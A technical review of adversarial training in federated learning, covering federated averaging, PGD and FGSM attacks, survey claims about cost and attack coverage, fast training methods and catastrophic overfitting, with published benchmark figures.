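# Adversarial training in federated learning: its cost and the attacks it misses

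## How adversarial training is combined with federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. These holders, called clients, can be phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists systems in use, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, voice recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit analysis across financial institutions.

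An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial training generates these examples against the current model throughout training and teaches the model the right answers to them. In federated adversarial training, some or all of the clients do this on their own hardware with their own data.

### Federated averaging

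The standard algorithm comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who also coined the term federated learning. A model is a long list of numbers, its weights $w$, and training adjusts them in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts the current weights $w_t$ to them. Each selected client $k$ then trains locally. It splits its $n_k$ examples into small batches and, for each batch, computes the loss (a number measuring how far off the model's answers are) and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. With batches of size $B$ and $E$ passes over the data, a client takes $E n_k / B$ such steps before it sends anything. It then uploads its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server takes a weighted average:

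$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the clients in the average hold, so a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. The server broadcasts the result and the next round begins.

Averaging the weights of two good neural networks can produce a very bad one, but starting both from the same weights can prevent this. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. In federated learning, the server's broadcast gives all clients the same starting weights in every round.

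The algorithm also has clients compute more so that they can communicate less often. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, and for many kinds of model they considered computation "essentially free" by comparison. Adversarial training, however, requires a lot of computation.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", as shown in the copy printed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many small changes add up. In a linear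 model with $d$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight moves the output by $\varepsilon m d$. The change in output grows with the number of inputs, which is large for an image, even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

A claim that a model is robust means little until someone states what the attacker may do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did so with a perturbation set $S$, which contains every alteration the attacker is allowed. For images the usual choice lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$, often 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of a digital image. (In the literature this is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$.) Training then has the objective

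$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution they come from, $\delta$ the alteration and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed alteration that hurts the model most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: find weights for which even that alteration does little damage. If the inner maximum is small, no alteration in $S$ fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. The guarantee stops at the edge of $S$.

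Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds the altered input in steps:

$$x^{(j+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{(j)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(w, x^{(j)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The altered input after $j$ steps is $x^{(j)}$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how the loss would change if each pixel changed. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the gradient's sign, so each pixel moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The network's weights stay fixed during these steps. PGD-10 is this procedure with ten steps, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a related method that takes one step and needs less computation. Mądry and colleagues started each run at a random point inside the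 perturbation set, then trained the network on the resulting inputs as if they were ordinary examples. Danskin's theorem justifies training on these inputs for smooth functions. Neural networks do not fully meet its conditions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

Adversarial training is evaluated by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within a stated perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps and $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Because robust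 accuracy varies with the attack even for the same model, reported figures can't be meaningfully compared unless the attack is stated.

*SafeLM* (2026) tested federated language models on AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks with adversarially altered text. Adding adversarial training to federated averaging raised accuracy on the altered text from 63.7% to 74.2% and lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 87.3% to 85.1%.

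### One round with both

Putting the two methods together requires little new mathematics. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, write the adversarial objective as a weighted sum over clients, which in the notation used so far is

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x_i^k+\delta, y_i^k)\right)$$

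where $x_i^k$ is the $i$-th example of client $k$. Each maximum concerns one example only. A client can therefore attack its own examples without seeing anyone else's, and the sum is the same as if all the data sat in one place. The training is not the same. After its first local step a client attacks its own copy of the model, no longer the shared one, and Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the robustness lost in federation to the way this pushes client models further apart.

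*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to combine adversarial training with federated learning. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used 51 clients, which held equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. They generated adversarial examples using PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255 and $\varepsilon$ = 8/255.

1. The server sends the current weights to the clients.
2. Each client draws a batch of $N$ labelled examples and picks $K$ of them to alter.
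3. For each of the $K$, the client runs ten PGD steps with the weights held fixed.
4. The client computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the mixed batch, $\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_w L(w, x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}, y_i) + \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \nabla_w L(w, x_i, y_i)$, and updates its weights.
5. If the round includes further batches, the client generates new adversarial examples for each, because the old ones were aimed at weights that have since changed.
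6. The client uploads its weights and the server averages them as before.

The altered images stay on the client, and the upload is no larger than in ordinary federated averaging, so the extra work within a round falls on the clients, in step 3. This does not show whether training needs more rounds.

The fraction $K/N$ is the mixing ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and adversarial loss equally, while Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples alone, a ratio of 1. Zizzo and colleagues used 0.5 in the set-up above and obtained 35.6% robust and 70.3% clean accuracy, a few points below what the same training achieved on pooled data.

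Zizzo and colleagues also tested the method in a harder, more realistic set-up, using handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users, with only three clients per round. The client datasets were non-IID, meaning that their distributions differed, because people's handwriting differs. Training failed to converge when the ratio was 0.5 or 1.0 from the start. It worked when clients trained at 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and at a higher ratio for the remaining 2,300. Moving to 0.5 gave 27.7% robust and 74.8% clean accuracy, while moving to 0.8 gave 33.7% and 72.3%. Ordinary federated averaging on the same data reached 0% robust and 82.6% clean accuracy. Using more adversarial examples raised robust accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy and gave clients more work. Zizzo and colleagues found the schedule by trial, and they point out that such a search may not be possible in a real federation,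 where nobody can look at the data.

### Which attacks, and by whom

The min-max objective of adversarial training addresses only evasion attacks, one of several families of attack set out by the US standards agency NIST in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, as in the panda example. A poisoning attack corrupts training itself, through false data or, in federated learning, through false model updates. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and sets off later with a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker could add a small visual pattern to some training pictures of green cars and label them as birds. The trained model would then classify any green car with that pattern as a bird. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model, such as whether a certain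 person's record was in the training set.

The danger of an evasion attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or build a substitute and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the target. A company can limit outsiders to black-box attacks by keeping its model behind a web service, but a federated system cannot limit its clients this way because it sends them the weights at the start of each round. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, conclude that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion.

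Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how vulnerable clients are to attacks from one another. In their example, many users train a spam filter together, and one of them tests messages against the local copy until one gets through, then sends it to the others. In the experiments, 40 clients with non-IID data trained a CIFAR-10 model by federated averaging, without any defence, and then attacked one another with PGD-10. The attacks, which were limited by the total size of the change (an $\ell_2$ norm of 4.5) instead of the change to each pixel, reduced accuracy from 93% to zero.

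On CIFAR-10, an outsider with a separately trained substitute model cut accuracy to 2%, almost as low as a client could, so being a client gave an attacker little advantage. It mattered more on the other two datasets. Outside attacks left accuracy at 13% on celebrity photographs and 25% on fake-news detection, while attacks by a client cut both to zero. Clients that each trained alone on CIFAR-10, without ever sharing a model, kept 33% accuracy when attacked by their peers, but their clean accuracy was only 38%, which is why they would want to federate.

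An evasion attacker needs only one client, and a former client will do. Xiong and colleagues note that poisoning studies, by contrast, commonly assume control of 10% to 25% of all clients, which for an application like Gboard could mean more than 10 million users. The evasion attacker also crafts the inputs locally, so the server has nothing to detect. If clients have somewhat different models, the attacker has to rely on adversarial examples that transfer between them. Xiong and colleagues derive a bound on how differently the losses of two clients' models respond to the same altered input, and one term of the bound grows with the difference between the clients' mixes of classes.

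### Phones and hospitals

"Client" covers two very different populations, which Avent and colleagues term cross-device and cross-silo. The typical values below are theirs.

| | Phones and sensors (cross-device) | Hospitals and firms (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Availability | a fraction at any one time | almost always |
| Participation | usually once per training task | possibly every round |
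| Dropouts | 5% or more per round | few |
| Main bottleneck | often communication | computation or communication |

A typical cross-device system selects between 50 and 5,000 devices per round and may accept a phone only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Adversarial training is poorly suited to these conditions because it can take many passes over the data to produce much robustness, and a phone that appears once may make very few. Generating adversarial examples also strains memory and power, as Avent and colleagues warn. And since the server may stop waiting once enough devices have replied, a phone slowed down by PGD risks replying too late for its data to contribute to that round. These constraints are much less of a problem for a hospital that has its own servers and takes part in every round.

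An attacker's access to the model also varies. A malicious firm in a cross-silo federation receives the updated weights every round, while a phone that took part once has an outdated copy. The phone's owner still gets the finished model if it also runs on the device, as a keyboard model does.

For either population, whether the defence is worth having depends on how much computation, memory and communication it requires from clients, who must run it on the machines they already own, and on which attacks still succeed against the resulting model.

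## What surveys say about cost and coverage

Surveys of attacks and defences in federated learning often criticise adversarial training for demanding too much of clients and protecting against too few attacks. Avent and colleagues published the first list of its difficulties in this setting in 2019, and Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, repeated most of it. Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh (2024), in *Federated Learning*, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, made similar criticisms. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST in 2025, assessed the method for machine learning in general. Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, and Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, credit it with protecting against clients that corrupt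 training.

Five of these seven works call adversarial training expensive, but none of the five gives a measurement to support this. The claim that adversarial training misses some attacks has better support, though the evidence comes from experiments on pooled data.

| Survey | Claim about adversarial training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Avent and colleagues, 2019 | Expensive for clients | Argument, no figures |
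| | Protects only against the type of alteration used in training | Citations |
| Hallaji and colleagues, 2022 | Time-consuming, may exhaust clients | None |
| | Helps mainly on cases used in training | Citations |
| Shirvani and colleagues, 2024 | Costly and time-consuming | Argument, no figures |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Needs massive data, lightweight clients cannot afford it | None |
| | May be unstable against complex black-box attacks | None |
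| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Expensive, but one of three defences that have held up | Argument for the cost, citations for the method |
| Alhawas and Rassam, 2026 | Weakens backdoors as part of a larger defence | Citation |
| Raj and colleagues, 2026 | Can mitigate one model-poisoning attack | None |

### The list from 2019

Avent and colleagues noted that many defences against evasion had given only a false sense of security, but that adversarial training did make models somewhat harder to fool, even for attackers who had the weights. They doubted whether the method would carry over to federated learning, and presented their doubts as open questions.

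Adversarial training can need many passes over the data, but a cross-device model may train on each example only a few times. Avent and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 10 million devices help train a typical cross-device model over 500 to 10,000 rounds, so the training data includes a great many examples. An experiment could settle whether a large supply of fresh examples makes up for the lack of repetition, but they cite none.

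Another concerned the perturbation set. Someone has to choose the bound ε before training starts. If it is too small, the model stays open to alterations that a real attacker would make. If it is too large, the original label no longer fits some altered inputs, and the model learns to ignore differences that matter. With pooled photographs, an engineer can look at some altered pictures and judge whether the bound is reasonable. In a federation nobody can inspect the data beforehand, and a bound that suits one hospital's scans might allow alterations that erase a faint lesion in another's. Avent and colleagues cite earlier work for the difficulty of setting bounds even on pooled data, and they infer for themselves that the problem extends to federated learning. The inference is plausible, but Hallaji and colleagues, Shirvani and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all leave it out of their discussions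 of adversarial training.

Later authors did take up one doubt, which concerned non-IID data. Researchers had developed adversarial training mainly for IID data, in which all examples come independently from the same distribution, and Avent and colleagues considered it unclear how the method would perform when clients' data differed. Zizzo and colleagues gave a first answer a year later, finding in their handwriting experiments that training could fail to converge.

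Hallaji and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2022 that the practicality of adversarial training in federated learning needed further research, and did not mention this result. The paper they cite at that point, by Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), is about a different problem, which is that models trained to ignore small changes can also come to ignore changes that alter the right answer. That problem is relevant to the choice of ε, but it is not evidence about clients with different data.

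### Too much computation

The most common complaint about adversarial training is that it takes a lot of computation. This is also the easiest complaint to believe, since a client has to run several gradient steps on an example before it can learn from it. Vassilev and colleagues give this explanation. Shirvani and colleagues say instead that engineers must examine every training example for an adversarial flaw and then train the model again, which is less accurate because it describes repairing a finished model rather than adversarial training.

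Avent and colleagues consider reusing adversarial examples to save work, but judge that this would still take significant computing resources from clients. They don't quantify "significant", and none of the listed surveys reports how long a round takes with and without adversarial training on a given device, or how much memory and battery it uses. Without such figures, the claim that adversarial training takes too much computation has no clear meaning, because how much is too much depends on the client. Li and colleagues at least limit their claim to lightweight clients in cross-device systems. They also cite a remedy, FedRBN, in which better-equipped clients train adversarially and pass robustness on to the rest, so even on their account some clients can handle the training. Hallaji and colleagues call the method computationally demanding without distinguishing between types of federated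 learning.

Alhawas and Rassam offer a possible explanation for the missing figures. They found that most evaluations of federated defences leave out communication costs and energy use, although these are among the most important constraints on small devices. Their warnings about cost concern defences in general, and heavy cryptography in particular, so they do not show that adversarial training is too demanding for a phone.

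Besides adversarial training, Vassilev and colleagues single out two defences against evasion that have stood up to attack. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common prediction, which gives a provable guarantee against changes of limited total size. Formal verification proves mathematically that no allowed alteration changes a network's answer, but it scales poorly to large networks. They write that both add computation during training and trade some accuracy for robustness. Switching from adversarial training to either one would therefore not spare a client the extra computation or the loss of accuracy.

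### Too much data

Li and colleagues write that adversarial training relies on a massive volume of training data, and that this increases the computation needed on local devices. The demand for data and the demand for computation need different evidence and different remedies. A hospital short of computing power can buy a faster server or let training run overnight, but neither would help if it had too few scans of a rare disease.

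Needing more data is also different from needing more passes over the same data, which worried Avent and colleagues. A clinic with 500 scans has too little data but can train on it a hundred times, while a phone with thousands of typed sentences may only have time to train on them once.

Li and colleagues cite no source for the claim that adversarial training needs massive datasets, and they do not say how much data would be enough. Even if they are right, the need for data is an odd objection to federated adversarial training, because federated learning exists to let clients learn from more data than any one of them holds. The objection would be much stronger against a client training a robust model alone.

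### Too few attacks covered

Avent and colleagues wrote that adversarial training typically improves robustness only to the specific type of adversarial example used in training. Hallaji and colleagues wrote similarly that it often improves resilience for "cases utilized during the training", but their wording can also mean that the model resists only the exact examples it was trained on. That reading is false, because Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model correctly classified about half of the altered test images, none of which were used in training.

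The version of the claim about types of alteration is sound. Hallaji and colleagues support it with two 2019 papers, by Engstrom and colleagues on rotated or shifted images and by Tramèr and Boneh on training against several perturbation sets together. Both papers report experiments, so on this point the survey literature rests on measurements. The models in those experiments learned from pooled data, but splitting the data among clients seems unlikely to make a model resist alterations it wasn't trained on.

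Shirvani and colleagues write that adversarial training is still far from handling attacks flawlessly, and that existing methods reach a worst-case accuracy of about 90% on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They don't specify the attack or the perturbation set, or connect the figure to federated learning. MNIST is also a much easier task than CIFAR-10, on which Mądry and colleagues' model reached half that accuracy.

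Li and colleagues also claim that robustness may be unstable against complex black-box attacks, which is harder to assess. They infer this from the accuracy a model loses when it is trained on altered inputs. That loss is real, but making more mistakes on ordinary photographs does not by itself make a model easier to attack, and they give no reason that applies specifically to black-box attacks.

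An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and rely on queries, so a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. If a black-box attack succeeds where PGD has failed, there are two likely explanations. PGD may have missed harmful alterations within the perturbation set, in which case the model was less robust than it seemed. Or the black-box attacker may have used alterations outside that set. Li and colleagues do not say which they mean. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe two black-box attacks, one that estimates gradients from queries and one that searches along the boundary between right and wrong answers, but they report no result for either against an adversarially trained model.

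Vassilev and colleagues are more favourable to adversarial training. Researchers have broken many proposed defences against evasion, including 13 in one study by Tramèr and colleagues, and adversarial training is among the few to have survived such scrutiny. Vassilev and colleagues add that training against stronger attacks makes the model more resilient. This links the two complaints, since a stronger attack usually takes more gradient steps. A client can save computation by training against a weak attack, but the model may be less robust.

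### Evasion and malicious clients

Some of the confusion in these surveys comes from using "malicious client" for two kinds of attacker. One kind, like the spammer in Kim and colleagues' example, tries to evade the trained model, and adversarial training addresses this kind of attack. The other uploads false weights to corrupt training. Adversarial training on the honest clients does not stop this, because the attacker can skip the PGD steps and the server in ordinary federated averaging includes whatever weights it receives.

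Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training as one mitigation for evasion attacks. For poisoned updates in federated learning, they instead list aggregation rules that try to exclude malicious updates, limits on the size of updates, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to reduce the influence of any one contribution.

In their review of threats, Raj and colleagues devote far more space to poisoning than to evasion. Their tables cover 11 kinds of poisoning attack, six kinds of backdoor and three kinds of evasion, which otherwise gets a single paragraph of about 130 words. The only attack they say adversarial training can mitigate is a poisoning attack in which a client hides malicious neurons in parts of the network that its main task barely uses, and they give no result to support this. Their text correctly describes evasion between clients as an attack at test time, but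 a table wrongly describes it as the manipulation of training data, which would lead a reader who relied on the table to look for the wrong defence.

Alhawas and Rassam list evasion among attack surfaces but leave it out of their taxonomy of attacks. They have a better case for linking adversarial training with malicious clients, because they discuss it as part of FLIP, a defence against backdoors. In FLIP, honest clients search for a pattern that could act as a trigger, then train the model to answer correctly when it is present. This resembles ordinary adversarial training, but FLIP searches for one pattern that works on many inputs, whereas PGD searches for a separate small change to each input. Evidence that FLIP weakens backdoors therefore doesn't apply to training with PGD, nor does evidence about PGD training apply to FLIP.

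The terminology is confusing in other ways too. Hallaji and colleagues count generative adversarial networks as a form of adversarial training, although these train two networks against each other, usually to produce realistic artificial data. They also include a method that protects the privacy of training records. Its min-max objective resembles the one for evasion, but the inner step maximizes an attacker's success at guessing whether a record was in the training set, without altering any inputs. Their last example only adds noise to a model's outputs. Li and colleagues list evasion in one table as an attack on the model's usefulness, then discuss it in their chapter on attacks against privacy.

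Shirvani and colleagues present adversarial training as protection from "outside threats", directly after a defence against backdoors. They leave open whether training remains feasible when some clients are hostile, and answering this requires experiments with malicious clients. Avent and colleagues had already pointed out that hostile clients matter for evasion too, because a client could poison training to make adversarial training less effective and then attack the weakened model with altered inputs. They suggested combining adversarial training with a defence for the training process, such as a more robust way of aggregating updates, and described such combined attacks as largely unexplored.

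## Computation: the price of generating adversarial examples

The surveys give no figures for the extra computation, but anyone can estimate it, because generating adversarial examples takes the same operations as ordinary training. To learn from a batch, a client runs the network forward to get its answers and the loss, then backward to get the gradients for the weights. A PGD step also takes one forward and one backward pass, this time to get the gradients for the pixels. If a client takes $s$ PGD steps on a fraction $r$ of each batch and then trains on the whole batch, its cost relative to ordinary training is about

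$$1 + rs$$

With PGD-10 on every example ($s = 10$, $r = 1$), a client does 11 times the work of ordinary training. With PGD-7 on half of the examples ($s = 7$, $r = 0.5$), it does 4.5 times the work. Zizzo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clients, which ran PGD-10 on half of each batch, did six times the work.

*Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2026) gives the same formula and the same 4.5 for its own experiments, in which five clients trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from counting passes, so it does not test the formula, but timings from centralised training do. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared three kinds of training on the same network and graphics card. Going through CIFAR-10 once took 13.1 seconds with one forward and one backward pass per batch, 25.4 seconds with an attack step added,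 and 104.9 seconds with seven attack steps. Training with attack steps therefore took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as training without them, where the formula gives 2 and 8. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9. The formula can slightly overestimate the ratio because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights.

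How much adversarial training burdens a client depends on how long its ordinary training takes. Aldahdooh and colleagues' adversarial runs took about six hours each on one workstation graphics card. Over 50 rounds and five clients, that averages under a minute and a half per client per round, for 10,000 images each. A hospital with such a card could easily handle this. A phone that ordinarily trained for two minutes per round would need 22 minutes with PGD-10, and at a steady power draw it would use about 11 times the energy. By then the server might have stopped accepting updates for that round. The two minutes are hypothetical, since all of these timings come from graphics cards. The formula covers a single batch, so a client's total computation also depends on how many rounds the training takes.

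### A single step from a random start

Taking one attack step instead of ten cuts the multiplier from 11 to 2. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM in 2014, but later researchers dismissed the idea because the resulting models failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues made it work by changing the attack's starting point. Their procedure for each batch is as follows.

1. Change every pixel by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
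2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of this altered image.
3. Move each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Wong and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$.
4. Clip the total change to each pixel so that it stays within $\varepsilon$.
5. Update the weights on the result.

The robustness gained from FGSM training depended heavily on the attack's starting point and step size. With $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a model trained on FGSM examples that started from the unaltered image had 0% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. A random start raised accuracy to 44.0%, and lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0%.

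Wong and colleagues describe the method as just as effective as PGD training, and the evidence for this is good on MNIST. Using formal verification on small networks, they proved that 96.8% of test digits would keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), against 96.7% after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, however, PGD-7 with the same network and schedule reached 50.7%, 4.6 points more than FGSM, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

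Wong and colleagues' best-known result is a CIFAR-10 model that reached 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, compared with 4,966 minutes for Mądry and colleagues' original code on the same card. FGSM accounts for only a small part of that difference. Wong and colleagues also used 16-bit arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which makes the weight updates larger and then smaller during training. With these two changes, PGD-7 reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, after 10 passes over the data instead of 205. Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM then made training another 2.8 times faster. A client that wants the stronger attack can therefore still train much faster by making the other two changes, though 16-bit arithmetic only speeds up training on chips designed for it.

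### Reusing gradients across repeated batches

Shafahi and colleagues had already found a way to avoid the second pass. During ordinary training, the backward pass runs from the loss to the first layer. Extending it to the input gives the gradients for the pixels with almost no extra computation. But each backward pass gives only one attack step, and the weights change straight afterwards. The method therefore trains on the same batch several times in a row.

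1. Add the current alteration $\delta$ to the batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and collect the gradients for the weights and for the pixels together.
3. Update the weights, move $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the pixel gradients' signs, and clip it.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ turns, then carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

Training makes $1/m$ as many passes through the dataset to compensate, so the total work is the same as in ordinary training. With $m = 8$, a CIFAR-10 model took 785 minutes to train, five minutes more than with ordinary training. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.8%, one percentage point higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-7 model. Its clean accuracy was 86.0%, about a point lower.

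Clean accuracy fell as batches were reused more, from 91.5% when each batch was used twice to 83.9% when it was used ten times. Gradient reuse also gained less from the cyclic learning rate than FGSM did. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, it needed 80 passes through the data to reach 45% robust accuracy and FGSM needed 15, so it took 17.4 minutes and FGSM took 6.3. Shafahi and colleagues also worried that a model might forget a class whose informative examples all came early in a pass. A federated client that holds only a few classes is already close to that situation, so the method might suit it badly.

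To compare low-compute methods under equal conditions, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than 20 of them and trained each three times on CIFAR-10 with the same network, 100 passes over the data and no extra images. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. LIET, the strongest single-step method in the table, withholds label information to keep training stable.

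| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Gradient reuse | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

"Averaged weights" refers to a running average over one model's successive training steps, not the server's average over clients. Pan and Yao also used it for the faster methods, so the last row is the right comparison for them. LIET came within half a point of that row in 37% of the time, and both had a peak memory of about 1.4 GB. FGSM from a random start was seven points behind, and its three runs had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Such wide variation is typical of a method that sometimes breaks down during training.

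### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this breakdown catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, a model's robustness to PGD suddenly drops to almost nothing, while it remains robust to FGSM.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded catastrophic overfitting in detail by training a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM and saving its weights at short intervals. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass over the data, and most of the fall took only 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would have missed the failure. Testing with a weak PGD attack would not have revealed it either, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

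FGSM is prone to this failure because it computes the gradient once and then takes one large step. This works if the loss rises roughly linearly from the starting point to the edge of the perturbation set. A model can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless example. PGD recomputes the gradient after each short step, so it follows the curve. Once FGSM's examples are harmless, the model is in effect training on clean data with twice the computation.

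In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argued that a random start helps by making the total change to the image smaller, not by adding variety. Wong and colleagues had credited variety because FGSM from an unaltered image changes nearly every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, which leaves smaller changes out of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the total change with a random start is smaller on average than the full FGSM step, whose length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for an image with $d$ pixel values. A linear approximation to the loss is more accurate over this shorter distance. This also explains why a random start stops being enough when the perturbation set is large. With $\varepsilon$ = 16/255, FGSM with a random start gave 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10.

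### Explanations and remedies from 2026

To find the cause of the collapse, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, whose robustness had stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse, to those of the collapsed model. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The training loss therefore hardly pushes the weights along the line, so they can drift away from the robust region and ordinary training does not bring them back.

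Pan addresses this by restoring the averaged weights whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value so far. Pan added this rule to a single-step method that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none collapsed with it. AutoAttack accuracy with the rule averaged 50.45%, practically the same as PGD with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, roughly half as long as PGD training.

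The evidence for the rule itself is weaker than these results suggest. The rule was triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the two harder datasets, where the results came from the underlying method alone. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The rule is also sensitive to its threshold. One run ended at 50.6% with a threshold of eight points, but with a threshold of ten the rule failed to prevent the collapse and the run ended at 7.9%. The rule also could not save plain FGSM training, whose averaged weights eventually drift as well.

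Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapsed model to one with a backdoor, although no attacker is involved. In their account, FGSM's alterations contain a faint pattern for each class, and the model learns to identify the class from that pattern instead of the image. It then does very well on FGSM examples but fails on any attack without the pattern. At $\varepsilon$ = 16/255, their collapsed model scored 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10.

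To test the idea, they added a penalty that discourages the alterations for a class from resembling each other. This prevented the collapse, and final PGD-10 accuracy was 34.0%. The result supports the account reasonably well, though other penalties unrelated to triggers also prevent collapse. Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed models contain some weights far from the average for their layer. Their main remedy penalises these outliers. In all three runs it kept training stable at 16/255 and gave 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, where ordinary FGSM with a random start ended at zero. A round of training on clean images repaired collapsed models at first, but the collapse tended to return.

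Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed step size. They attacked a collapsed model trained with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, using FGSM steps of different sizes. The model withstood a step of 6/255 but failed at 2/255. It had learned to resist changes of about the size it trained on and had become vulnerable to smaller ones.

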